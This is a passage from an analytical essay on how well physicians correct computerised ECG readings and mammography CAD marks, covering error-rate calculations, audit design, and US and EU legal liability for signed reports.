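A trial of screening for atrial fibrillation in people aged 65 or over provides the data to calculate the missing rate. In *Accuracy of diagnosing atrial fibrillation on electrocardiogram by primary care practitioners*, Mant, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2007) had software and general practitioners (GPs) read the same ECGs, without showing the GPs the software's answer. Two cardiologists, who saw neither set of readings, supplied the correct diagnosis, and a third decided when they disagreed. Most ECGs went to two practices each, and 42 GPs returned 1,454 readings of twelve-lead tracings.

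The software reported atrial fibrillation in 93 of the 1,454 readings and was wrong in 10. The GPs rejected 7 of those 10, a correction rate of 70 percent, but they also rejected 12 of the 83 correct reports. Their wrongful override rate was therefore 14.5 percent, well above the break-even rate of 7 / 83 = 8.4 percent. If the GP's reading had always replaced the software's, errors among these 93 readings would have risen from 10 to 15, although the difference between 12 wrong changes and 7 right ones could easily be due to chance.

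In the other 1,361 readings, the software had not reported atrial fibrillation, and it had missed the condition in 16. The GPs caught 8 of these, but they also reported atrial fibrillation in 111 of the 1,345 readings where there was none. To avoid adding errors overall, they could have been wrong in at most 8 / 1,345 = 0.6 percent of those readings, but they were wrong in 8.3 percent. Accepting their changes would have raised the number of errors from 16 to 119, an increase that chance cannot explain. A study that looked only at the software's positive statements would have found 5 additional errors and missed the other 103.

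These GPs read the ECGs without seeing the software's interpretation, so they were not overreading in the usual sense. If they had seen it, they would probably have agreed with the software more often, which would have lowered both their correction rate and their wrongful override rate. Mant and colleagues also point out that nobody normally sends a GP 100 ECGs to read, and that the GPs could not feel the patient's pulse or ask about symptoms. GPs in other studies did better. In the meta-analysis *Accuracy of methods for diagnosing atrial fibrillation using 12-lead ECG*, their pooled specificity was 96 percent, meaning they wrongly diagnosed the condition in about 4 percent of people without it. That is half the rate in the English study, but still far above 0.6 percent.

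Doctors also varied widely around the average. Individual GPs reported atrial fibrillation in 0 to 44 percent of patients who did not have it, and two of the 42 GPs were more accurate than the software. The two cardiologists disagreed with each other on only 7 of 2,592 ECGs, or 0.27 percent. An expert could therefore plausibly stay below the break-even rate, though most GPs could not.

### Weighing the harm

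The calculations so far have given a missed case of atrial fibrillation the same weight as a false diagnosis of it. The English data show how much the results depend on this equal weighting. Each row of the table applies a different rule to the same 1,454 readings, treating the cardiologists' diagnosis as correct.

| Rule for diagnosing atrial fibrillation | Missed | False | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
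| Follow the software | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Follow the GP | 20 | 114 | 134 |
| Diagnose if either reports it | 8 | 121 | 129 |
| Diagnose only if both report it | 28 | 3 | 31 |
| Ask a cardiologist when they disagree | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Diagnosing atrial fibrillation when either the software or the GP reports it finds 8 more cases than following the software alone, but it also produces 111 more false diagnoses. It is the better rule only if a missed case does at least 111 / 8 ≈ 14 times as much harm as a false diagnosis. That might be true if a specialist sees each patient before treatment starts, because a false diagnosis would then usually lead only to an unnecessary referral. It is much less likely if the GP prescribes an anticoagulant the same day.

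The formula can include such weights. If leaving a false statement in place does harm A, and deleting a true one does harm B, the review helps only if

A × ec > B × (1 − e)h.

If deleting a true diagnosis were twice as harmful as leaving a false one, the break-even rate in Swedish primary care would fall from 5.3 to 2.6 percent.

The Swedish data allow a rough estimate of A. Of the 36 patients whose doctor accepted the error, 12 started anticoagulants. If a third of the 48 patients in the calculation would also have started them without the review, the review keeps 16 people from starting the drugs. At the bleeding rate that Lindow and colleagues cite, those 16 would have had about 0.5 to 0.7 major bleeds a year. The benefit is somewhat smaller, since a few people would have bled even without the drugs.

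B is harder to estimate. Deleting a true diagnosis raises a patient's risk of stroke only if she loses treatment or never gets it as a result. Many patients with atrial fibrillation on their ECG presumably already have the diagnosis and a prescription, and one mistaken report might not change either.

### Easy cases, difficult cases and a floor under the error rate

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, published the same equation for mammography CAD. There, e is the share of cancers the software fails to mark, h is the share of marked cancers that the reader still misses, and 1 − c is the share of unmarked cancers that she misses. The equation can be rearranged as

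h + e(1 − c − h).

With perfect software, e is zero and the reader still misses a share h of the cancers, so better software cannot bring the miss rate below h unless the readers also change. The term in brackets is how much more often the reader misses a cancer when the software has missed it, and it determines how much improving the software lowers the miss rate.

Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic numbers. In their example, 900 of 1,000 cancers are easy to detect and 100 are difficult. The software fails to mark 7 percent of the easy cancers and 41 percent of the difficult ones. Readers miss 14 percent of easy cancers when the software marks them and 18 percent when it does not. They miss 40 percent of difficult cancers when the software marks them and 90 percent when it does not. In total, readers miss 189 cancers.

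If engineers cut the software's failures on easy cancers to a tenth, it marks 57 more cancers, but readers still miss 187. If they do the same for difficult cancers, it marks only 37 more, and the number missed falls to 171. Average rates would hide this difference, so it is better to apply the formula to each class of cases separately and add the results.

The same holds for ECGs. In Sweden, the program was wrong in 34 percent of its flutter statements and 7 percent of its fibrillation statements. If doctors corrected 53 percent of the errors in both groups, they would remove about 180 errors per 1,000 flutter statements and 36 per 1,000 fibrillation statements. The break-even rates would be 27 percent for flutter and 3.9 percent for fibrillation. A cardiologist who can check only some reports should start with flutter.

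### What it costs to show the machine's answer

The correction rate depends partly on whether the physician sees the machine statement before making up her mind. Tsai's residents agreed with 67.7 percent of wrong statements they could see, and reached the same wrong conclusion 34.6 percent of the time when they could not. If these rates applied to a program that is wrong in 90 of 1,000 statements, the residents would leave about 61 errors uncorrected when they saw the statements and 31 when they did not. Showing the statements would therefore result in about 30 fewer corrections. The difference for atrial fibrillation could be much larger or smaller, because the residents read many kinds of ECG.

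Hiding the statements can also cause mistakes. If it raised the wrongful override rate by 3.3 percentage points, the additional mistakes on the 910 correct statements would cancel out the 30 corrections. Tsai's figures suggest a larger rise, since the residents were 15 points more accurate with a correct computer reading than without it.

An independent reading is therefore most useful for finding disagreements, which someone else should usually settle. In the English study, the GPs and the software disagreed on 138 of 1,454 readings. If a cardiologist had decided those, only 11 errors would have remained, compared with 26 from the software and 134 from the GPs. If the GPs had simply agreed with the software, the cardiologist would have had no disagreements to review.

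A newer study suggests that this kind of agreement is common. In *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, 196 physicians read single-lead tracings like those from a smartwatch. Their odds of misreading atrial fibrillation were 32 times as high when the automated reading was wrong. Part of that increase is probably because harder tracings mislead both software and people. Frequent practice with smartwatch ECGs protected the physicians, but clinical experience and confidence did not.

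### Why better machines make the check harder to evaluate

The correction rate is hard to estimate precisely when the machine is accurate, because there are few errors for physicians to correct. If an audit finds ten wrong statements and physicians corrected eight of them, the estimated rate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 97 percent.

An audit needs roughly 62 machine errors to measure a correction rate of 80 percent to within about ten percentage points. The table shows how many statements experts would have to reread to find that many errors, and the break-even rate if physicians correct 80 percent of errors.

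| Machine error rate | Statements to reread | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 690 | 7.9% |
| 1% | 6,200 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 62,000 | 0.08% |

As the machine improves, the physician has to be right almost every time the machine is right, or her review adds more errors than it removes. Checking whether she meets that standard also becomes much harder, so a hospital could go years without noticing that its review had become harmful.

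The calculation assumes that c and h stay the same while e falls, but they may not. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may become less attentive as a machine becomes more dependable. The opposite could happen to h, because a physician who trusts the program more will override it less.

### How to audit the check

An audit should start with a random sample of all signed ECGs, including those the machine called normal and those the physician left unchanged. Experts then reread the tracings without seeing the machine's text or the signed report. One expert is not enough, because the median accuracy of cardiologists reading ECGs was 74.9 percent in a meta-analysis cited in *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*. Two cardiologists and an arbiter worked well for atrial fibrillation in the English study, but auditors should check statements about infarcts or thickened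 walls against scans where they exist.

The auditors sort each statement by whether the machine was right and whether the signed report was right. They can calculate e, c and h from the four resulting counts. They should report correct and incorrect changes separately, because a modification rate adds the two together.

Experts can find the net benefit by judging only the statements that physicians changed. The reduction in errors, ec − (1 − e)h, equals the number of right changes minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of statements. Suppose physicians changed 60 of 1,000 atrial fibrillation statements, and experts judge that 48 changes were right and 12 wrong. The review then removed a net 36 errors. Estimating the correction rate still requires rereading a sample of the 940 unchanged reports, because that rate depends on how many errors physicians left in place.

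When the software makes too few mistakes to measure how often readers correct them, planted errors can supply more. Alberdi and colleagues suggest slipping fictitious cases with incorrect CAD output into readers' normal work. They intended these cases to remind readers that the software can fail, and thought this would probably work better than showing examples during training but be more controversial. The same cases could be used to measure the correction rate. If readers corrected 80 of 100 planted errors, the uncertainty range for that rate would be 71 to 87 percent, regardless of how accurate the software was.

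The planted cases should be real mistakes the program has made, and rare enough that readers do not become suspicious of every statement. Someone must make sure no planted report reaches a patient's record or changes her care.

The system can record how long each report stays open before the physician signs it. If the modification rate falls, these times would help show whether the software has improved or physicians are checking more hastily. The system can also hide the machine's text on a random share of ECGs until the physician has entered her own reading. Comparing these readings with those made with the text visible would show how much it influences her.

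No published ECG audit appears to have combined all of this. Mant and colleagues came closest, with blind readings of positive and negative ECGs, but their GPs were not confirming a printout. Chiu's team at Cedars-Sinai counted changes to real reports but did not judge which changes were right.

The London study of AI as a second reader, by Warren and colleagues, is a better example from mammography because it lets us count right and wrong changes separately. The arbiters rejected 2,307 false alarms and 93 correct recalls. The AI raised so many false alarms that even if the arbiters had rejected all of the roughly 437 correct recalls, they would have removed more errors than they introduced. But their decisions did more harm than good if missing one of those cancers was over 25 times as bad as a needless recall. That ratio is not absurd, since Freer and Ulissey's radiologists recalled about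 20 women for each cancer they found.

### Reading time and money

Seeing the computer's reading saved Hillson's physicians 15 seconds per ECG. The printout would have to be hidden on every ECG, because hiding it only on those labeled atrial fibrillation would reveal the label. The Swedish health centers recorded 15,799 ECGs in six months, so at 15 seconds each, hiding the printouts would add about 66 hours of work. At Tsai's rates, it would prevent about 29 of the 89 false statements from surviving, which is more than two extra hours for each one. Physicians would also catch other errors, but they would make more wrongful overrides.

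The cost of the review depends just as heavily on which ECGs it covers. At Medicare's $8.35 per reading, having a physician check 1,000 atrial fibrillation statements costs $8,350. If she removes 48 errors and adds none, each error removed costs $174. If she wrongly overrides 2 percent of the correct statements, she adds 18 errors, and the cost per net error removed rises to about $280. Checking all 15,799 Swedish ECGs at the same fee would cost about $132,000, or $3,200 for each of the 41 false statements that the doctors corrected. That last figure overstates the cost per correction because a full review would also correct other errors. It still supports Lindow and colleagues' proposal to recheck only the ECGs behind new prescriptions.

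One drawback of confirming ECG readings in emergency departments is that it interrupts clinicians. *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG* reports that at one hospital the computer labels about 60 percent of triage ECGs borderline or abnormal, and a clinician must look at those immediately. Letting the rest wait would prevent about 40 percent of the interruptions. Whether that is safe depends on how often patients with a "normal" reading are having a heart attack, and on how many of those heart attacks a hurried clinician would catch.

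### Context, delay and training

The formula counts a correction the same whenever it is made, even if it comes too late to help the patient. An audit should therefore record whether each correction was made before anyone acted on the wrong statement.

The calculation also counts readings rather than treatment decisions. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, a false computer statement changed the treatment residents chose without detectably changing how they read the ECG. If residents respond this way, e, c and h could all look acceptable even though patients had unnecessary procedures.

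A physician can also contribute knowledge about the patient that is not in the tracing, which a comparison of readings will not capture. Mant and colleagues estimate that a GP's diagnosis of atrial fibrillation would be right about 66 percent of the time in patients with an irregular pulse, compared with 41 percent in the people they screened. The figure is higher because more of the patients with an irregular pulse have the condition, not because the GP reads their ECGs any better. Similarly, a physician who knows that a patient has chest pain can order more tests after an ECG that she and the machine have both correctly read as normal.

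Training can change the rates. Half of the practices in the English trial had received a one-hour session on reading ECGs about three years earlier. Nurses from those practices wrongly reported atrial fibrillation in 11 percent of people without it, compared with 21 percent for nurses from the other practices. GPs from the two groups of practices showed no clear difference. An hour of teaching is a small burden compared with the harm of so many false diagnoses, although the trained nurses were still far less accurate than the software.

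Reviewing ECGs gives physicians practice. Alberdi and colleagues cite an old observation from industrial control that automation leaves people only the most critical tasks and takes away the routine work that kept them skilled. If hospitals let machines sign the easy ECGs, physicians would read fewer tracings, and their correction rate on the difficult ones could fall. An audit soon after the change would miss this decline because the physicians would still have the skills they built by reading every ECG.

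## Who is legally responsible for a confirmed reading

A physician who signs an ECG report is legally responsible for its contents, even if software generated all of it. If a wrong reading harms a patient in the United States, the patient can sue the physician who signed it, the doctor who acted on it and the hospital. The patient can also sue the software's maker, but the software's label and federal device law give the maker defenses that physicians lack.

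Courts have rarely ruled on a computer's ECG reading or a CAD mark, so predictions about such cases depend mostly on general malpractice rules, which vary somewhat between states.

### What the signature commits the physician to

By signing, the physician adopts the report as her own professional finding, but she does not guarantee that it is right. The legal test is whether she used the skill and care of a reasonably competent physician, so an honest mistake on a difficult tracing may not be malpractice. But she cannot excuse a careless reading by saying the machine made the mistake first, because her job was to check the machine.

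A physician who signs a reading can also be obliged to act on it. According to the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Cardiology* (1993), a cardiologist who reviews a hospital's routine ECGs must make sure someone acts on the results. If she sees a dangerous finding, she may have to evaluate the patient herself. The text is old and states may differ, but it suggests that an overreader who corrects a report without telling anyone has not fully met her duty.

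In practice, a physician can release a report without checking it. An opinion published by the Supreme Court of Ohio (2013) describes a chest X-ray that an emergency doctor read as normal. A radiologist then noted a cloudy area in the right lung but did not send a notice of the discrepancy. The next day, a second radiologist released the first radiologist's report by pressing a button, without reviewing the work, as hospital policy allowed. If a hospital confirmed computerized ECG readings this way, each report would carry a physician's name even though nobody had checked the computer's reading.

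In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted the position that physicians are responsible for how they use an AI system's output. They should be able to justify following a recommendation and should document their reasons for departing from one. Each state board can adopt or ignore this guidance. Boards can discipline a doctor, but a patient who wants compensation normally has to sue.

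Federal law sets qualifications for physicians who interpret mammograms, but no comparable federal law does so for ECGs. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and its regulations, only a qualified physician may interpret mammograms, and that physician must have read at least 960 examinations in the previous two years. The report must name the physician and give an overall assessment, and the clinic must send the patient a plain-language summary within 30 days. A clinic therefore cannot make CAD software the official reader.

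### A false ECG statement left standing

A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the physician owed her a duty, that the physician breached the standard of care, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury did her real harm. Suppose a program prints "atrial fibrillation" for a 70-year-old woman who has a normal rhythm with extra beats, and an overreading cardiologist signs the report unchanged. The woman's own doctor relies on it to prescribe an anticoagulant, and six months later she has a major bleed.

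The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Wesenick v Mohan* (2022) suggests that the cardiologist owed the woman a duty even though they never met. In that case, a 53-year-old man came to an emergency room with a racing heart, and his ECG showed signs of a heart attack in the back wall of the heart. The emergency doctor phoned the cardiologist on call, who told him where to admit the patient and, by the emergency doctor's account, said "I'll take it from there." The cardiologist never looked at the ECG, and the patient died the next day.

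In the Michigan case, the cardiologist claimed that he had no duty until another doctor formally requested a consultation at 1:30 a.m. The court held that a jury could find otherwise, because he had directed the patient's treatment over the phone. An overreader takes a more direct part in the diagnosis, since she examines the tracing and signs the report. But the case did not involve a computer reading, and the court decided only that it could go to trial, not that the cardiologist was liable.

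To prove a breach, the woman would need an expert to testify that a careful cardiologist would have corrected the statement. The defense could reply that overreading cardiologists left 28 percent of false atrial fibrillation statements uncorrected in the study by Anh's team. This would help the defense but not decide the case, because the jury has to consider this particular tracing. A competent reader could miss small P waves that show in only one lead, but if the P waves are obvious in several leads, a high error rate among other cardiologists is a weaker excuse.

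The patient would not need a software expert to sue the doctor. Holland & Knight (2018) describe a New Jersey case in which a woman died after taking weight-loss drugs that a doctor's computer program had recommended. The court allowed a physician to testify that the drugs were inappropriate, although he knew nothing about the program's code. Similarly, a cardiologist who didn't know how a program produced an ECG report could testify that the report was wrong.

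Causation depends heavily on timing. If the woman's doctor prescribed the drug from the unconfirmed printout, the overreader's later mistake mattered only if a correction would have led the doctor to stop the drug. In the Michigan case, the estate's expert said the patient could have been saved only within six hours of the start of the heart attack. The phone call came about four hours in, but the six hours had passed by 1:30 a.m. Whether the cardiologist could have caused the death therefore also depended on when his duty began. An overreader who signs a day later could make a serious mistake about a heart attack without being legally responsible for the damage.

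The woman must also show that the drug probably caused the bleed. Suppose patients like her have one major bleed per 100 people a year without the drug and three with it. The drug then accounts for

(3 − 1) / 3 = 67 percent

of the bleeds among those who take it, which is enough to make it the more likely cause. If the drug raised the rate only from two to three, it would account for 33 percent, and she would need other evidence.

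Without a bleed, she could claim little beyond the cost and worry of needless treatment. None of the twelve Swedish patients who started anticoagulants because of a false reading had a recorded major bleed. Lawsuits therefore reveal only a small part of the errors physicians leave uncorrected, and are a poor measure of how often overreading fails.

### A CAD mark dismissed

If a radiologist dismisses a CAD mark on a faint cluster of calcium and the patient has cancer at that spot a year later, the radiologist clearly owed her a duty, and the dispute would be about whether the dismissal met the standard of care.

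A CAD mark by itself proves little, because only about one in 400 lies on a cancer and a careful radiologist has to dismiss nearly all of them. Diagnostic Imaging's *Ignoring breast CAD findings need not breach standard of care* reports a study in the journal *Radiology* that reached the same conclusion about marks on areas that experienced radiologists judge to be benign or normal. R. James Brenner, then president of the Society of Breast Imaging, told AuntMinnie in 2005 that the standard is the judgment of a reasonable radiologist, "not the fact that a CAD mark was there." He added that a radiologist who considers a mark and decides not to recall the patient is responsible for that decision.

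The radiologist would be in a weaker position if she had noticed a suspicious mass and dismissed it because the software left it unmarked. The software's approved instructions forbid this, and a plaintiff could use them as evidence of carelessness, although a device's label alone does not determine what a competent physician should do.

The woman must also prove that the delay changed her outcome. Suppose she would have had a 40 percent chance of survival with an earlier diagnosis and now has a 10 percent chance. Under the traditional rule, her family could not recover damages for her death, because she would probably have died even with an earlier diagnosis. Michigan's statute bars claims for a lost opportunity to survive unless the opportunity was greater than 50 percent. Some other states allow compensation for the lost chance, which here is 30 percentage points.

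A radiologist might also face a claim for not using CAD. In 2005 a consultant to breast centers told AuntMinnie that no jury would accept a radiologist's reasons for doing without it. In a 2013 survey by Mezrich, most breast radiologists considered CAD the standard of care. But the large American studies found that CAD did not improve detection, and a radiologist could now cite them to defend reading without the older software. That defense would be weaker for not using newer systems if trials continue to favor them.

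### Who can face which claim

The table lists the main claims against each party and the defense it would probably raise.

| Party | Possible claim | Probable defense |
|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | Followed a wrong statement or ignored a right one without reading the tracing carefully | A competent doctor could have made the same decision |
| Overreader or radiologist | Signed a wrong report, or told nobody about a dangerous finding | The error was reasonable, or came too late to matter |
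| Hospital | Negligence by its staff, or its own failure to organize the work safely | The physician was independent |
| Manufacturer | Defective design, inadequate warnings or false advertising | The physician had to decide, or federal law bars the claim |

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, but many American physicians are independent contractors. In a New York case that FindLaw reproduces, a court cleared Beth Israel hospital partly because the patient's family had chosen his cardiologist. A hospital would find that defense harder to use for an overreader, since patients do not choose her and may not know she exists. The hospital can also be at fault itself, for instance if it gives one cardiologist too many ECGs to read or has no way of getting her corrections to the treating doctor.

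*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a 2023 Supreme Court of Alabama decision published on FindLaw, deals directly with a software company's share of the responsibility. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for a heart check because his father had died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic ran several tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software compared them with set limits and produced a report. The report described his ultrasound measurements as normal. It also listed his ECG as normal, but a doctor, not the software, had read the ECG. Sampson died of an inherited disease of the heart muscle less than three weeks after the clinic gave him the results.

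The court dismissed the negligence claim that Sampson's widow brought against HeartWise. Under its contract with the clinic, HeartWise was responsible for entering the data and supplying the software, and the doctors were responsible for interpreting the results and referring patients. The court accepted that HeartWise could have been negligent if it had entered data wrongly or used inaccurate limits, but the widow had not alleged either mistake, and her experts did not criticize the software's limits. The doctor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died, and a cardiologist testifying for the widow said that the ECG was too poor to interpret.

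HeartWise still faced a fraud claim. It had promised in its brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis," and Sampson's mother testified that she and Sampson had looked at the company's website before booking. The court held that a jury should decide whether Sampson had relied on HeartWise's claims. One of the nine justices dissented on this point, because Sampson's intake form listed his sister as the source and his mother could not say what he had read online. The court also revived the negligence claims against the doctors, but only because the doctors had never asked the lower court to dismiss those claims.

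A company can avoid liability for a diagnosis by leaving it to the physician, but it can still be sued if its advertising implies that the product can make the diagnosis. Makers of ECG programs and CAD face the same conflict between cautious labels and confident sales material.

### The few cases about ECG readings and CAD marks

Most of what physicians know about lawsuits over computer ECG readings comes from settlement reports and lawyers' advice. Pilcher (2018), in *Medical Malpractice Insights*, describes a 34-year-old man who came to an emergency department with crushing chest pain. The computer reported signs of ischemia, but the emergency doctor read the ECG as normal. The hospital discharged him after two days with a diagnosis of anxiety. He saw a cardiologist three times over the next three months, but the cardiologist never looked at the original ECG. The man then had a massive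 heart attack and needed a transplant, but could not have one.

The emergency doctor said that he always ignored the computer because he had more experience. He was wrong to override it in this case, since even the defense's expert agreed that the ECG showed significant ischemia. The case settled for $6 million before trial, but a settlement sets no legal rule, and this one does not show how to divide the blame between the doctor who misread the ECG and the colleagues who did not check it.

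Pilcher advises doctors who disagree with the computer to document why. Ryan Shuirman, a malpractice defense lawyer, told the medical journalist Kusterbeck that an emergency doctor should address each computer finding and explain why any she rejects do not apply. Otherwise the patient's lawyer can argue that the computer identified the fatal problem and the doctor ignored it.

The advice to explain each change is sensible in a single case but time-consuming across thousands. At Cedars-Sinai's modification rate of 31.3 percent, spending 30 seconds on each explanation would add about 2.6 hours of work per 1,000 ECGs. It could also discourage corrections, because a physician who agrees with the machine would have nothing to write. The Federation of State Medical Boards partly avoids this problem by expecting physicians to have reasons for agreeing as well.

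*Gray v. Fairview Gen. Hosp* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2004) appears to be the only American appellate ruling on mammography CAD. A radiologist read Diane Gray's June 1998 screening mammogram as negative. Twenty-one months later she learned she had breast cancer, and she died in 2003. Her lawyers argued that the 1998 image showed suspicious calcium that the radiologist should have investigated.

The radiologist had not used CAD. For the trial, the defense had Michael Ulissey, who co-wrote the early study that favored CAD, run the old film through a CAD system. The system marked nothing. Ulissey testified that when the computer leaves a calcium deposit unmarked, there is a more than 99 percent chance that the film shows no malignant calcium.

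Even if that figure is true, it is almost no help in judging Gray's case. Among 1,000 women at screening, about five have cancer, and about one of those cancers appears as calcium. A randomly chosen woman therefore has a 99.9 percent chance of having no malignant calcium before anyone runs the software. But Gray's later tumor contained microcalcifications, as Ridley reports in *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door*. Experts were already arguing about calcium on the 1998 film, so the chance that it was malignant was much higher than one in 1,000. A jury would need to know how often CAD misses cancers that radiologists have also missed.

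The jury found for the radiologist. On appeal, Gray's lawyers argued that the CAD result was hearsay, an out-of-court statement by someone the other side cannot question. The court disagreed, because a computer is not a person and Ulissey had testified about what he saw on its screen. The lawyers also challenged the software's reliability, but because they had not done so at trial, the court considered only whether admitting the evidence was an obvious error that had made the trial unfair. It found that it was not, partly because both of Gray's experts had seen her later mammograms before judging the one from 1998, and one of them had noticed the calcium only after seeing the later ones.

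In *Gray*, the appeals court expressly declined to decide whether the testimony should have been excluded. Ridley reports that an article about the case by Brenner, Ulissey and the defense lawyer went further, describing the ruling as affirming the use of CAD results as reliable supporting evidence. The court also gave no weight to the fact that radiologists were not required to use CAD in 1998, so a result can count as evidence even if no doctor had to obtain it. The ruling therefore helps lawyers who want to introduce a CAD result, but it does not establish that the result is reliable.

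### Whether to keep the marks

The radiologist's final report is part of the medical record, but whether CAD marks are also part of it has been disputed since clinics began using them. Most clinics have discarded the marks. An engineer at R2 Technology told AuntMinnie in 2005 that he believed users had thrown away over eight million sets. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *The State of CAD for Mammography*, 72 percent of providers in a later survey never or rarely saved them, because they thought discarding them would make lawsuits less likely. Of the radiologists in Mezrich's survey, 82.2 percent worried that stored marks could lead to more lawsuits or greater liability.

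Leonard Berlin, a radiologist, told AuntMinnie that if CAD marks a spot where cancer later develops, jurors will assume the radiologist made a mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a study in which mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly when AI had found what they missed. Berlin advised radiologists to note in the report that they had used CAD, but saw no duty to keep the marks after signing. Thomas Greeson, a healthcare lawyer, agreed, adding that the same software can mark a speck of calcium on one scan of a film and miss it on the next. Innolitics' *KODAK MAMMOGRAPHY CAD ENGINE*, a summary of FDA data, reports 92 percent reproducibility for that system in a small test. A saved mark might therefore not appear if an expert ran the film again.

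Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had testified in malpractice cases, thought the greater danger was having no record. A missing CAD result can look as though the radiologist is hiding something, whereas a saved one might show that the software also missed the cancer. Destroying evidence, which lawyers call spoliation, can bring a legal penalty. In federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if someone destroyed them to keep them from the other side. A claim quoted in the later Diagnostic Imaging article, that jurors must presume missing evidence to be unfavorable, is therefore too strong. State rules vary, and routine deletion before anyone expects a lawsuit is much less risky than deletion afterwards.

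Discarding the marks also protects radiologists less than it seems to. In *Gray*, the defense created a CAD result four years after the mammogram, and a patient's lawyer could do the same with newer software. Diagnostic Imaging has suggested that future versions might make it look as if CAD could easily have detected an old cancer at the time. A radiologist who kept the original marks could show what CAD had marked when she read the mammogram.

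The stronger case is for keeping the marks and a record of the software version, under one policy for every patient. Freedman warned that saving some marks and not others would look bad in court. A complete set would also let jurors see the hundreds of marks that the radiologist rightly dismissed, not just the one that fell on a cancer. Hospitals need the same records to measure how often readers correct the software.

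### How device law protects the manufacturer

FDA approval usually comes with a statement of what a device is for, and these statements leave the decision to the physician. A radiologist using Kodak's CAD system must read the mammogram before looking at the marks, and the system is not meant to replace her judgment or reverse a decision to do more tests. The FDA's 2001 approval of RapidScreen, which looked for lung nodules on chest X-rays, allowed its use "only after the physician has performed an initial interpretation." GE Healthcare similarly leaves the physician to confirm, edit or delete its ECG program's readings.

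These statements help the manufacturer in two ways. It can argue that its software was never meant to be accurate without a physician's review, and that the physician's decision, not the software, caused the injury. In most states it can also rely on the learned intermediary rule, which requires a company to warn the physician, but not the patient, about a medical product's risks. The label does not excuse every defect. For example, a company that knew its program often missed pacemaker signals might still be liable even if it had told physicians in general terms to check everything.

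Some manufacturers have much stronger protection. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 prohibit states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from the federal ones or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court considered a catheter that had burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding form of review, which requires the company to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The court held that a jury applying state law could not override that approval by finding the design or label inadequate.

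Under the ruling, a patient can still sue the company if it broke a federal requirement, for example by making the device differently from the approved design, and state law imposes the same duty. She can also sue the doctor, because the bar protects only the device and its maker.

The first mammography CAD system, R2's ImageChecker, had this protection. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998) reported that it had received premarket approval, which Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER* dates to June 26, 1998. A woman whose cancer the system failed to mark would therefore have had great difficulty arguing that R2 should have designed it better or given radiologists stronger warnings, though the approval would not have affected her claim against the radiologist.

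The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved this kind of software from class III, the category for the riskiest devices, to class II. According to Mondaq, the change took effect on February 21, 2020, and manufacturers no longer need premarket approval. They instead use the 510(k) route, showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

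The 510(k) route gives a company less protection from lawsuits than premarket approval does. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed design claims over a pacemaker part cleared through 510(k), because the FDA had compared the part with an older device and had not reviewed its safety as it would for premarket approval. The 2020 order made it easier to bring a new CAD system to market, but it probably also made it easier for patients to sue the maker.

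Manufacturers may still have some protection from claims over labeling. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the order includes eight specific labeling requirements. Courts have sometimes held that detailed federal rules for one kind of device bar states from demanding different warnings. A claim that a CAD label should have carried another warning could therefore fail even if a claim about the software's design could proceed. No reported decision seems to have tested this for CAD.

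ECG machines and their programs generally reach the market through 510(k) as well, so *Riegel* would not normally protect their makers. A 2016 law exempted from FDA regulation some software that advises doctors, but not software that analyzes medical images or signals such as an ECG.

If *Riegel* does not stop patients from suing the makers of ECG programs, other reasons must explain why such cases are rare. One is that a physician reviews the program's reading before deciding on treatment. Another is cost, because the patient would need experts to show that a better design was possible, whereas a cardiologist can testify that the doctor misread a tracing. The patient may also never learn what the machine printed, since the signed report replaces it.

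### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

From December 2026, patients in the European Union will find it easier to sue a software manufacturer. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It explicitly defines software as a product, whether it runs inside a machine or on a remote server. An ECG program that a clinic bought earlier generally remains under the old law, although a substantial modification may bring it under the new one.

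The manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if the company was not negligent. The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the patient shows is likely, unless the company proves otherwise.

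The directive also makes the manufacturer liable to the patient for the full amount when a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law. A Swedish patient who bled after a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation could therefore sue the ECG company even though her doctor should have noticed the error.

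The patient would still have to show that the program was defective, and a wrong reading alone would not prove that. The court would consider how much safety people are entitled to expect, taking the instructions into account. A program that is wrong 9 percent of the time when it reports atrial fibrillation might pass this test if its maker discloses the rate and tells doctors to check each reading. The patient would have a stronger case if the program did worse than advertised, or if the maker knew of a fault and failed to supply a safety update.

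National law still governs the doctor's own liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed rules to help people sue negligent users of AI systems, but it abandoned them in 2025.

### Whether the signer should carry the liability

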